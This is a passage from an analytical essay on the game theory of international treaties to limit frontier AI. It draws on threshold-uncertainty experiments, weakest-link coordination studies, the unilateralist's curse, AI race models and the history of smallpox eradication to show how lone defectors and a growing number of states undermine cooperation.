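|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 24 | yes, but it isn't needed |
| 2, 5, 5 | 2 | 6 | 24.75 | no |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2 | 6 | 23.5 | yes, with 0.5 to spare |
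| 3, 3, 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 | yes, with 1.5 to spare |
| 2, 2, 8 | 2 | 6 | 18 | yes, with 6 to spare |

These numbers fit the pattern Caparrós and Finus find. A full treaty is easiest to keep when most states want a level slightly below the average and one state wants far more and pays the others. In one of their examples, adding such a state to an unstable treaty among the other three makes it stable.

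They also find that the differences which make a treaty more stable tend to come with smaller gains, much as Barrett found for summation goods. Changing the valuations from 2, 4 and 6 to 3, 3 and 6 makes the treaty more stable, but it cuts the gain from 6 to 1.5 because the states already reach 3 without a treaty. This is only a tendency, however. With valuations of 2, 2 and 8 (last row), the treaty is both valuable and stable, because only one state has a strong interest in it and that state knows nobody else will pay.

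### When the keenest state is the weak link

In the AI version of the example, the payment goes in the opposite direction, because a treaty at level 4 has to hold High back. If we ignore any prize for being ahead, High gets 16 inside the treaty and 18 if it leaves and goes to 6. Middle gets 8 either way. If Low leaves, the other two go to 5 and Low gets −2.5. The three payoffs from leaving again add up to 23.5, so the full treaty holds, but Low has to pay High between 2 and 2.5.

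The reversal also changes which differences between states help. Suppose two states value each step at 2 and a third values it at 8. This was the sturdiest group in the table for the sea wall. For AI, the third state would get 32 by leaving and going to 8, while each of the others would get −2.5 by leaving. Keeping everyone in would therefore take a total of 27, but the treaty yields only 24. The hardest case for a treaty among all states is thus a single state that wants AI much more than the rest, which is also the case people worry about most.

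A smaller treaty could still achieve much of the benefit of a full one. One of the cautious states could pay the enthusiast to stop at 5, and both would be better off than without an agreement. The other cautious state would contribute nothing and still benefit. The combined net benefit would be 22.5, compared with 24 under a full treaty and 0 if the enthusiast went to 8. In this example, bargaining with the likely defector matters more than getting more states to sign.

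To agree on a payment, governments must also know roughly what each gives up. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2011) shows that when each party to a weakest-link good knows only its own costs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient, including when the parties are alike beforehand. Talking before they choose can improve the result, but a state that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its sacrifice. High's acceptable payment lies between 2 and 2.5, so a small exaggeration could make the treaty fail.

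### A danger line that everyone can see

In the examples so far, every state knows exactly what each level is worth. In reality there may be a point beyond which catastrophe follows, and governments may not know where it is. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem with climate change in mind. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes their experiment, in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten.

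Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

This was a summation game, but with a known line it works much like a weakest-link game, because a group in which everyone buys 15 chips needs every chip to reach the line. Each player then finishes with €32.50. A player who buys nothing while the others buy 15 each saves €6 but pushes the group below the line, and finishes with €22.75. Each player therefore does better by contributing if the others do, so the fear of catastrophe turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

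In another version, the players knew only that the line lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Each extra chip within that range lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also pays each player €0.05, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1, while the group as a whole gets back €2. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips. But if everybody plans to do so, one player can gain €8 by not buying their ten expensive chips, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

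There were ten groups in each version.

| What was uncertain | Average number of chips per group | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought fewer chips than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 | 2% |
| The loss (€10 to €20) | 156 | 10 of 10 | 2% |
| The line (100 to 200 chips) | 77 | 0 of 10 | 82% |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 | 75% |

Players still cooperated when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the line was. They proposed higher targets than before, averaging about 166 chips, and then bought only about half that many. Only four of those twenty groups reduced the risk of catastrophe at all, none of them to below 80%, and in all four cases a spinning wheel then set the line above what the group had bought.

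In both failures with a known line, one player bought far fewer chips than promised, and the other nine lost their €15 as well. A known line gives everyone a strong reason to cooperate, but it doesn't protect the group from a member who ignores that reason.

### How precisely must the line be known?

In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty cooperation should survive. If the range of possible lines is w chips wide, one more chip lowers the risk by 1/w. Let X be the loss from catastrophe, c the cost of an expensive chip, and b what that chip pays its buyer directly. Buying the chip is then worthwhile for a player, when the rest of the group is doing its full share, if

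w ≤ X/(c − b).

With a loss of €15, a cost of €1 and a direct payment of €0.05, the boundary is 15.8 chips. Cooperation should therefore survive when the range is 10 chips and fail when it is 20.

| Possible positions of the line | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
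| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed where the theory predicted. With a range of 145–155, the six groups that weren't certain to succeed still had at least a 30% chance. With a range of 140–160, which most people would consider almost as precise, every group failed.

In real negotiations, information may improve as the danger gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people in Australia who played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player had $40 to keep or put into a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

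| Information about the line | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | 42% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | 38% |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | 61% |

Uncertainty did less damage here than in the one-off games, perhaps because players could see after each round whether the others were keeping their word. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions, but with only ten groups in each version, its apparent effect on the success rate could have been luck. Even with that warning, only two of the ten groups reached the $132 that guaranteed safety. The average group stopped close to $120, the middle of the range, although another $2 from each player would have removed most or all of the remaining risk.

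### When nobody can make up for a low contribution

None of these threshold experiments used the minimum rule. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) compared it with the sum rule in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, an experiment with 580 students in Vienna. Their design was close to Barrett and Dannenberg's, with groups of ten and a loss of €15. Under the sum rule, the group's total had to reach the line, while the minimum rule required each player to reach an equal share of it, so a line of 150 for the group became 15 for each player.

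In theory, uncertainty about the threshold should be less of a problem under the minimum rule. If each player's threshold is between 10 and 20 chips and everyone else buys 20, a player who drops to 19 raises the risk by about nine percentage points. The player loses about €1.36 on average by doing so, while a chip costs only €0.50 in this experiment. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to buy 20 chips, or for everyone to buy the same lower number within the range. Under the sum rule with a range of 100–200, the only equilibrium in which everyone buys the same number is the one where nobody buys any.

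The students first played without communicating, then played again in new groups after exchanging proposals and pledges. They learned nothing about the first result before playing again.

| Rule | Position of the line | Average chance of success without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 15 each | 30% | 90% |
| Minimum | 14–16 each | – | 46% |
| Minimum | 10–20 each | 2% | 15% |
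| Sum | 150 in total | 30% | 60% |
| Sum | 140–160 in total | – | 74% |
| Sum | 100–200 in total | 37% | 50% |

When the line was known and players made pledges, the results strongly supported the hopeful argument. Nine groups in ten succeeded under the minimum rule, compared with six in ten under the sum rule, and 99% of players bought at least the 15 chips they needed. When the line was uncertain, the minimum rule did much worse than the sum rule.

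Average contributions under the minimum rule were about the same whether or not the line was certain. But with the wide range, 5% of players bought nothing and 17% bought fewer than 15 chips. If one person in twenty buys nothing, about 40% of groups of ten will contain at least one such person. The other nine can partly make up for that person under the sum rule, but not under the minimum rule. With the minimum rule and the wide range, 40% of the groups were certain to fail because somebody had bought fewer than ten chips.

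An equilibrium is of little use if players doubt that everyone will choose it. A player who expects even one of the nine others to fall short has no reason to buy expensive chips, and an uncertain line makes that expectation more reasonable. Everyone can see what the others ought to do when the line is 15, but when it is a range, one player may think 20 is sensible, another 15, and a third that the whole effort is hopeless.

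The sum-rule results seem to contradict Barrett and Dannenberg, whose groups collapsed when the line was uncertain. The cost of the chips probably explains part of the difference. At €0.50 instead of €1, the boundary for cooperation moves from 15.8 to about 33 chips, which puts the 140–160 range on the safe side. The 74% success rate there fits the theory, but the boundary doesn't explain why groups facing the 100–200 range had a 50% chance of success. Carlsson and colleagues note that their players mostly kept their pledges, while those in Magdeburg did not. They suggest that five practice rounds in Magdeburg may have taught players to distrust one another, though Barrett and Dannenberg found no significant link between groups' contributions in practice and in the real game.

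All the players in Vienna were identical, so the experiment also leaves out the problem Low posed. The two difficulties could well make each other worse, since an already reluctant state can cite the uncertainty as a reason to do less.

### An agreed limit on AI is not the danger line

Governments considering limits on AI are in a worse position than the players who faced a range. Nobody knows which capability would make a system dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, or how much more development would produce it. The players knew the lowest and highest possible positions of the line and had good reason to believe what the experimenters told them. The reassuring result about uncertain losses doesn't carry over easily either, because those players knew they would lose between €10 and €20 if they failed, whereas some governments may doubt there would be any catastrophe at all.

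In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the uncertainty that cooperation can survive grows in proportion to the possible loss. If each player had stood to lose €150, the boundary would have been about 158 chips, and even a range of 100–200 would have been narrow enough. A government that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone might therefore hold back even if it has only a vague idea of where the danger begins. This is a reasonable inference from the theory, but no laboratory can test it with such stakes. It also applies only to governments that take the possibility seriously and think they would give up little by holding back in comparison.

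Negotiators could instead agree on a precise number, such as a maximum amount of computation for training a model. This would help in one respect, by making clear what every state should do and what it could expect of others, much as the number 15 did in Vienna. Pledges also helped most in groups under the minimum rule with a known threshold, so public commitments to the same number might be more useful than they seem.

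But a negotiated limit lacks the automatic penalty that made the known threshold so effective in the experiments, where falling one chip short brought the catastrophe and no player had to punish another. A state that trains a model with 1% more computation than a treaty allows will probably suffer nothing. If the limit is cautious, each government can tell itself that a small excess is safe. If the limit is generous, catastrophe may come even though everyone complies. In either case, the other states have to supply the penalty themselves, which brings back the problems of punishment that a weakest-link treaty was supposed to avoid.

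Climate negotiators have tried to base an agreement on such a line. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 presented a limit of 2°C of warming as the scientific view. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted science to set the limit because one chosen politically would not have been credible. Hurlstone and colleagues reply that no scientific view identifies 2°C as the danger line, and countries' pledges under the accord fell well short of what even that target required. Computation would be easier to measure than the effect of emissions on temperature, but a limit on it would be even less closely linked to the danger than the 2°C limit is. As training methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more dangerous systems.

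Warning signs could narrow the uncertainty. An AI system that did serious damage but left time to react might persuade governments that they were near the threshold. The Australian experiment suggests that such a warning would have to be quite precise to change behaviour. Hurlstone and colleagues also point out that the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop. States could also disagree about what a warning from an AI incident meant.

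None of these experiments offered a large private reward for defecting; a defector saved a few euros at most. In the 2012 game with a known line, a player who bought nothing while the others bought 15 chips each ended up €9.75 worse off, so a €10 prize for a lone defector would have made defecting profitable even though everyone knew where the line was. With AI, the prize and the uncertainty also reinforce each other. A prize would be useless to a state that was sure to be destroyed on crossing the line, but a state that doesn't know where the line is can hope to get ahead of its rivals before reaching it.

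## How does a larger number of jurisdictions change the incentive to defect?

The threshold experiments put six or ten players in a group, whereas a limit on frontier AI might have to hold among two states or several dozen. One problem with large numbers, already seen in Barrett's repeated game, is that the others lose more by punishing a defector when there are more of them. Fragmentation, an increase in the number of jurisdictions that decide independently, also has effects unrelated to punishment. Some of these make a defection more likely even though no single state is more tempted than before.

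### More states, more chances

If each of N states independently has a probability p of defecting, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Number of states | Chance of a defector if p is 1% | Chance of a defector if p is 5% | Highest p that keeps the chance at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 0.2% |

An agreement among fifty states is therefore as likely to hold as one between two only if each state's risk of defecting is about 1/25 as large. Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding states. If each state has a 5% risk of defecting each year, two states have twenty chances to defect over a decade, and the probability that at least one defects is 64%.

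The formula assumes that states decide independently. In practice, a technical breakthrough or an international crisis could tempt many governments at once. Suppose nine years in ten are calm, with a 1% chance of defection for each state, and one year in ten is tense, with a 41% chance. Each state's average risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one defector is much lower than if states decided independently.

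| Number of states | Independent decisions | Partly shared causes | All states always decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 46% | 5% |

Shared causes make defections cluster, so in a tense year about four of the ten states would defect together. Under a strict minimum rule, this is still better than having the same defections spread over several years, because one defector does as much damage as four. But it makes enforcement harder, because the remaining six states would have to deal with four offenders at once.

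Real governments probably fall somewhere in the middle column. They read much of the same research and watch the same rivals, but elections, coups and changes of leader happen in one country at a time.

### The most optimistic judge

A state can also defect with good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and releases the particles, which lowers the temperature for everybody.

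In their model, N agents consider an initiative whose true value to the world is V. Each agent sees V plus a random error of its own, and goes ahead if the result is positive. When V is negative, the initiative should not happen, but it happens if even one agent's error is large enough. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance of this is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

The next table measures V in units of the typical error (one standard deviation of a normal distribution).

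| True value of the initiative | 2 judges | 4 judges | 10 judges | 50 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 29% | 50% | 82% | almost 100% |
| −2 | 4% | 9% | 21% | 68% |
| −3 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 7% |

None of these judges is biased or selfish. As the group grows, the average of their independent estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which decides the outcome, gets further above it. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

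Removing the prize for defecting would therefore not remove this danger, but better evidence could. Halving the typical error, which is equivalent to moving from the first row of the table to the second, cuts the risk with ten judges from 82% to 21%. Research that settles how dangerous superintelligence would be is more valuable when more governments can build it.

An agent that favours an initiative can also correct for being one of several able to act. It should ask why nobody else has acted, and require a higher estimate of the initiative's value before going ahead. If the true values of initiatives vary about as much as the errors in the estimates, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a lone agent should act when its estimate is above 0, each of two agents only above 0.54, and each of four only above 1. They doubt that people can do such calculations in practice, so they also suggest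 that agents "comply in action, defy in thought" by deferring to a majority vote or to existing law.

National law is not enough when the effects cross borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even if every scientist obeys the law at home, the country with the most favorable view of the initiative is the most likely to allow it, so the same problem arises among countries. A vote among the countries able to undertake the initiative works only if the losers accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues consider a fifth nation that wants to vote with four others but intends to go ahead whatever they decide, and suggest that there may be good reason to exclude it.

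The curse also works in reverse, when any one member can block something that needs everybody, such as a treaty that every state must ratify. If each of fifty states has a 5% chance of refusing, the treaty again has a 92% chance of failing. Insisting on full membership is therefore a poor answer to fragmentation, unless there are few members or the states that might refuse don't matter.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice would have held back some dissenters who now look right, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. This objection is weaker for superintelligence. They note that the unilateralist's curse is more serious when an initiative is irreversible, as building superintelligence might be, whereas a society can recover from a mistaken leak.

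### A small share of the harm and all of the gain

Having more jurisdictions means that more states decide whether to defect. It can also strengthen each state's incentive to defect, because a small state bears only a small part of any harm it does to the world.

Suppose a state gains 1 by hosting a forbidden developer, and the developer causes expected damage of 20 worldwide. If the world consists of N equal states, each bears expected damage of 20/N.

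| Number of equal states | Host's gain | Host's share of the damage | Does hosting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 50 | 1 | 0.4 | yes |

Hosting starts to pay once there are more than twenty states, although the world as a whole loses 19 in every case.

Tax havens show that small states respond to this kind of opportunity. Laffitte (2024), in *The Market for Tax Havens*, traced the legal history of 48 havens and found that becoming one raised a country's income per head. Rising demand for offshore services helps explain why countries became havens. If that pattern carries over to AI, strict limits in large countries would create customers for a permissive jurisdiction. AI havens would be harder to set up, though, because a frontier laboratory needs chips and a great deal of electricity, while a letterbox company needs little more than a law and an office.

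Closing havens one at a time can make the last ones harder to close. Elsayyad and Konrad (2012), in *Fighting multiple tax havens*, show that each closure reduces competition among the remaining havens, so their business becomes more profitable and they are less willing to give it up. Suppose that six permissive jurisdictions share AI business worth 12, and that each will stop for a payment equal to its current share. Buying them out one at a time costs 2, 2.4, 3, 4, 6 and finally 12, for a total of 29.4. A single deal with all six costs only 12, provided it lapses if anyone refuses. As with minimum participation clauses, this works only if the six believe the deal would lapse. Joint deals are possible even among many states. In 2021, more than 130 countries, including many tax havens, agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies.

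A small state may still be tempted to defect when the harm is extinction, which no state escapes. Each citizen would lose everything, however small the country, but the gain from hosting a developer may be a fixed sum, which a small country divides among fewer people. Suppose a developer's presence is worth $5 billion to its host, and governments value each citizen's life at $1 million.

| Population of the host | Gain per person | Highest risk of extinction at which hosting pays |
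|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $5,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 million | $50 | 0.005% |

The small state will tolerate a hundred times as much risk as the large one. At 0.5%, the most it will accept, the expected loss to a world of eight billion people is $40 trillion, or 8,000 times what the host gains. Some governments would therefore still be tempted to defect, but only those that think the risk is very low. A government that put the risk at 5% would refuse whether its state was large or small.

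The effect disappears if the gain grows in proportion to population, because the gain per person is then the same everywhere. It also disappears for a ruler who mainly wants to stay alive, since extinction would kill the ruler of a small country as surely as the ruler of a large one. A country's size therefore predicts much better whether it would tolerate ordinary damage, such as hacking from a badly supervised laboratory, than whether it would risk human extinction.

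### Trusting one partner or fourteen

To cooperate in a trust game, a state also has to believe that the others will cooperate, which becomes harder as their number grows. The classic experiment is reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), and *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes its design. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every level of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every level of their own.

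Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Nobody could gain by free riding, and any number was a Nash equilibrium if everyone chose it, as on Hirshleifer's island.

In groups of 14 to 16, the students began with a wide range of efforts, but within ten rounds 72% of them were at the lowest level. Among students who played with one fixed partner, 90% reached the highest level within seven rounds. Pairs that changed partners every round showed no clear trend, so meeting the same person again evidently helped.

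The students in the large groups understood the game, but they feared paying for effort that somebody else would waste by choosing a lower level. When the experimenters made effort free, 96% of the students chose 7, the highest level, by the fifth round. After the cost was restored, 84% dropped to 1, the lowest level, within five rounds.

The more players there are, the more reliable each must be for cooperation to pay. If the others will each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50%. A single partner must therefore be more than 50% likely to choose 7, while each of fourteen partners must be more than 95% likely to do so. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several experiments of this kind, and they follow the same pattern.

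| Group size | Reliability needed from each other player | Groups whose lowest effort was 7 in round five | Groups whose lowest effort was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 71% | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 87% | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 91% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | about 95% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the collapse happens as groups grow from two players to six, so adding only a few capable states might make an AI treaty much harder to start. Governments have an advantage over these students because they can talk to each other. In the Vienna experiment, groups of ten did very well under the minimum rule when they knew the danger threshold and could exchange pledges. But in games like van Huyck's, which have no such threshold, communication has helped very small groups and given mixed results in larger ones.

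Weber found that a large group can succeed if it starts small. Two students played first, and others joined one or a few at a time until there were twelve. When the newcomers had seen the group's record, several groups kept their lowest effort above 1, and some reached 7. The lowest effort never rose above 1 in groups that began with twelve players or in groups whose newcomers hadn't seen the record.

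This seems to support starting with an agreement between two leading powers and letting others join later, though gradual growth suits states that may become capable in the future better than states that already are. The students waiting to join could not lower the group's result, but a capable state waiting to join an AI treaty can still build the system that the members have given up.

Exclusion worked even better in the laboratory. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) let players in groups of 8 and 24 choose their partners over 30 rounds. Two players interacted only if both agreed, and each player's result depended on the lowest effort among their partners. High-effort players excluded low-effort players, who soon raised their effort. Groups of both sizes reached the best equilibrium, with everybody interacting, and players earned 40% to 60%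 more than in games where they couldn't choose partners. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), adds that choosing partners helped even when exclusion did not reduce the excluded player's material payoff.

Governments can shut a defector out of trade or research, and the threat might persuade it to comply. In the experiment by Riedl and colleagues, exclusion also protected the players who imposed it, because an excluded player's low effort no longer affected them. The paper gives the example of a government that restricts travel from countries with weak health precautions. But restricting trade, research or travel can't protect a country from a superintelligence that its makers can't control.

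A third approach is to make promises conditional and binding. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) proposes that each player commit in advance to match the lowest contribution among the others. The promise is safe because nobody can end up contributing alone. If everyone makes it, though, any common contribution level is consistent with the promises, including the lowest. The model assumes that players judge a set of promises by the best outcome it allows. The scheme also relies on computer code that automatically carries out each promise from a deposit, and a government can deposit money but not its own restraint.

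### More teams in the race

The number of jurisdictions has a different effect once states are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

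The winning team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. A losing team gets 1 − e if the winner succeeds, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ, the importance of ability relative to cutting corners, is high, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that gives up a little safety improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But its carelessness does harm only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a tenth of the time with ten. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful as more teams join. With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

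The paper also derives the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when all teams know everyone's. With e at 0.5, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, μ = 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own capability, μ = 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability, μ = 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Nothing, μ = 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
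| Only their own capability, μ = 5 | 3% | 1% | 17% |
| Everyone's capability, μ = 5 | 10% | 22% | 38% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but in the fifth row, going from two teams to five makes it safer. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With ten teams, competition is so strong that even capable teams take risks, and the danger rises again.

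When every team's progress is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team. That lead shrinks as more teams join the race, from an average of a third of the capability range with two teams to an eleventh with ten.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The race is never more dangerous when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. Which of those two is safer depends on μ and e, as the table shows. The result is a better argument against publishing a ranking of laboratories in the middle of a race than against verifying a halt, because the teams in this model have no treaty and can use what they learn only to race. Under a treaty, the same knowledge, gained through inspections, can reveal a cheat in time for others to respond.

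*Racing to the Precipice* recommends reducing enmity and encouraging teams to merge. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends its model to a winner that has promised to donate part of its profits. If the winner donates half, to causes that all teams value as much as winning, effective enmity falls by half. With five teams, full knowledge and μ at 1, this cuts the risk of disaster from 67% to 45%. The promise works only if the teams believe the winner will keep it, and the paper concedes that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

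There is little evidence from actual play. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), AI language models played a racing game with two to five players. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Only the winner could lose earnings to a setback in that game, so the experiment provides little evidence about a disaster that everybody shares.

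### Independent and capable deciders

All these calculations treat every state as able to cause the harm. Most are not, and some of those that are make their decisions together. Compare two worlds in which each independent decider has a 5% chance of defecting in a given year:

| World | States | States able to build the system | Independent and capable deciders | Yearly chance of a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
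| One | 50 | 4, of which two decide as a bloc | 3 | 14% |
| Two | 12 | 12 | 12 | 46% |

The first scenario has four times as many jurisdictions as the second but less than a third of the risk, because the risk depends on how many jurisdictions can build frontier AI. Counting all fifty jurisdictions would have put the first scenario's risk at 92%. If an empire without advanced chips broke up into twenty republics, the danger from frontier AI would not change, but it would rise if one more country learned to build frontier systems.

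A bloc also has better incentives than its members would have separately. In the hosting example, the host gained 1 and each of the fifty states bore damage of 0.4. Ten blocs of five would each bear damage of 2, which exceeds the gain, so each would have reason to refuse. But a bloc must be able to stop a member from hosting, or to share the gain so that no member wants to. States that only issue joint statements still count as several deciders. A real bloc also makes more depend on a single decision, because all its members defect if it does.

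Paying a small state not to defect usually costs less than paying a large one. If a host stood to gain $5 billion, a coalition of a billion people could match that for $5 each. The coalition could also put pressure on a host that depends on its markets, banks or electricity. But many states could ask for the same payment. If any of fifty countries might host the one developer looking for a host, the coalition has to convince the other forty-nine that threatening to do so won't earn them anything.

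Counting only governments can also understate the number of deciders. When anyone can copy a piece of information, that number includes everyone able to release it. According to Bostrom and colleagues, four governments were thought to hold the secret of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it.

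### Which way the count is moving

Few states can yet lead frontier development. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat the race as one between the United States and China, and judge that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. The open-weight models compared earlier also suggest that the group of leading states is small, since all those named came from one of these two countries.

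A treaty, however, has to stop everyone who can cross its limit, and that group can grow even while the same two countries lead. Suppose a forbidden system needs 10,000 chips today and better methods halve the requirement every year. After five years, about 300 chips would be enough. The leaders might by then be using far more than 10,000 chips for their most advanced work, so the frontier would still appear open to only a few countries, but many more governments could afford the system the treaty was meant to prevent. Barnett and Scher warn that frontier training may not always need many thousands of advanced chips, though the pace of any change is uncertain and controls on chip sales could slow it.

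Open weights have already greatly increased the number of actors who could cause harms that require only running a model. Most people who download them do not act for a state and will never sign a treaty, so the relevant number is how many developers are able and willing to publish model weights.

Even slow growth in the number of capable states would strain an agreement. If the number rose from three to twelve, each state would have to cut its yearly chance of defecting from 5% to 1.3% to keep the yearly risk of any state defecting at 14%.

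## How have past treaties dealt with lone defectors?

Some agreements have lasted for decades among far more than twelve states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 198 states in the convention to protect the ozone layer and 190 in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The campaign to eradicate smallpox needed the cooperation of every country where the disease survived. In all three cases someone fell short, but the potential gain from doing so varied widely. With smallpox it was almost nothing, while with nuclear weapons it could be a government's survival.

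### Smallpox, where nobody gained by holding out

In 1967 smallpox was still spreading in 31 countries and territories and killed 1.5–2 million people. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) had made eradication a goal in 1959 but provided little money for it, as Miller, Barrett and Henderson note in *Control and Eradication*. An intensified programme began in 1967, after the members approved $2.4 million a year for it by a very narrow margin.

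Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, points out that eradication is a weakest-link good, so it succeeds or fails in the place with the worst conditions for it. But the countries with the worst conditions for eradicating smallpox wanted to be rid of it. Barrett estimates that India gained about $150 million a year from eradication, while eliminating smallpox there cost about $17 million extra. India had already tried alone and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial expertise.

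Rich countries had been free of smallpox since the 1950s, but they still had to vaccinate against cases from abroad. According to the official history of the eradication campaign, *Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988, chapter "Lessons and Benefits"), protection against smallpox cost the United States about $150 million in 1968, and complications from vaccination killed nine people. The United States contributed about $25 million to eradication over thirteen years, which equals two months of protection at the 1968 cost.

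The countries with smallpox spent about $200 million on eradication, on top of $98 million in foreign assistance. Barrett puts the benefits at 450 times the cost, counting only the international money and valuing a saving of $1.35 billion a year, discounted at 3%, at $45 billion. Including the $200 million lowers the ratio to 150. The higher figure may be closer to the truth, because most of these countries were already paying to control the disease. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes D. A. Henderson, who led the programme, as saying that with few exceptions they spent little more on eradication than they had on control.

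The last countries needed a lot of help, and another chapter of the official history, *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, records where much of it came from.

| Country | Year smallpox ended | Some of the outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1974 | vaccine from Iran |
| India | 1975 | more than $9 million from Sweden |
| Bangladesh | 1975 | more than $5 million from Sweden, Norway and Denmark |
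| Ethiopia | 1976 | nearly $2 million from the United States for helicopters, and $3 million in other American aid |
| Somalia | 1977 | about $2.2 million spent by WHO that year |

The campaign struggled to raise this money, even though Barrett calculates that eradication was worth about $5 billion to the United States, which would have gained even by paying the whole international bill. In February 1976, with smallpox apparently confined to Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that there was no money for the Ethiopian programme beyond April or May. Barrett suggests that donors hoped others would share the cost, and that the benefits were spread so widely within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), he concludes that the campaign very nearly failed. No country had a reason to keep smallpox, but the countries that most wanted it gone could still wait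 for one another to pay.

### The country that hid its outbreak

Somalia was the nearest thing to a defector in smallpox eradication. Ethiopia's last known patient fell ill on 9 August 1976, and WHO was preparing to announce that the world appeared to be free of smallpox. On 27 September, a laboratory in Atlanta found the virus in two samples from Mogadishu, the Somali capital.

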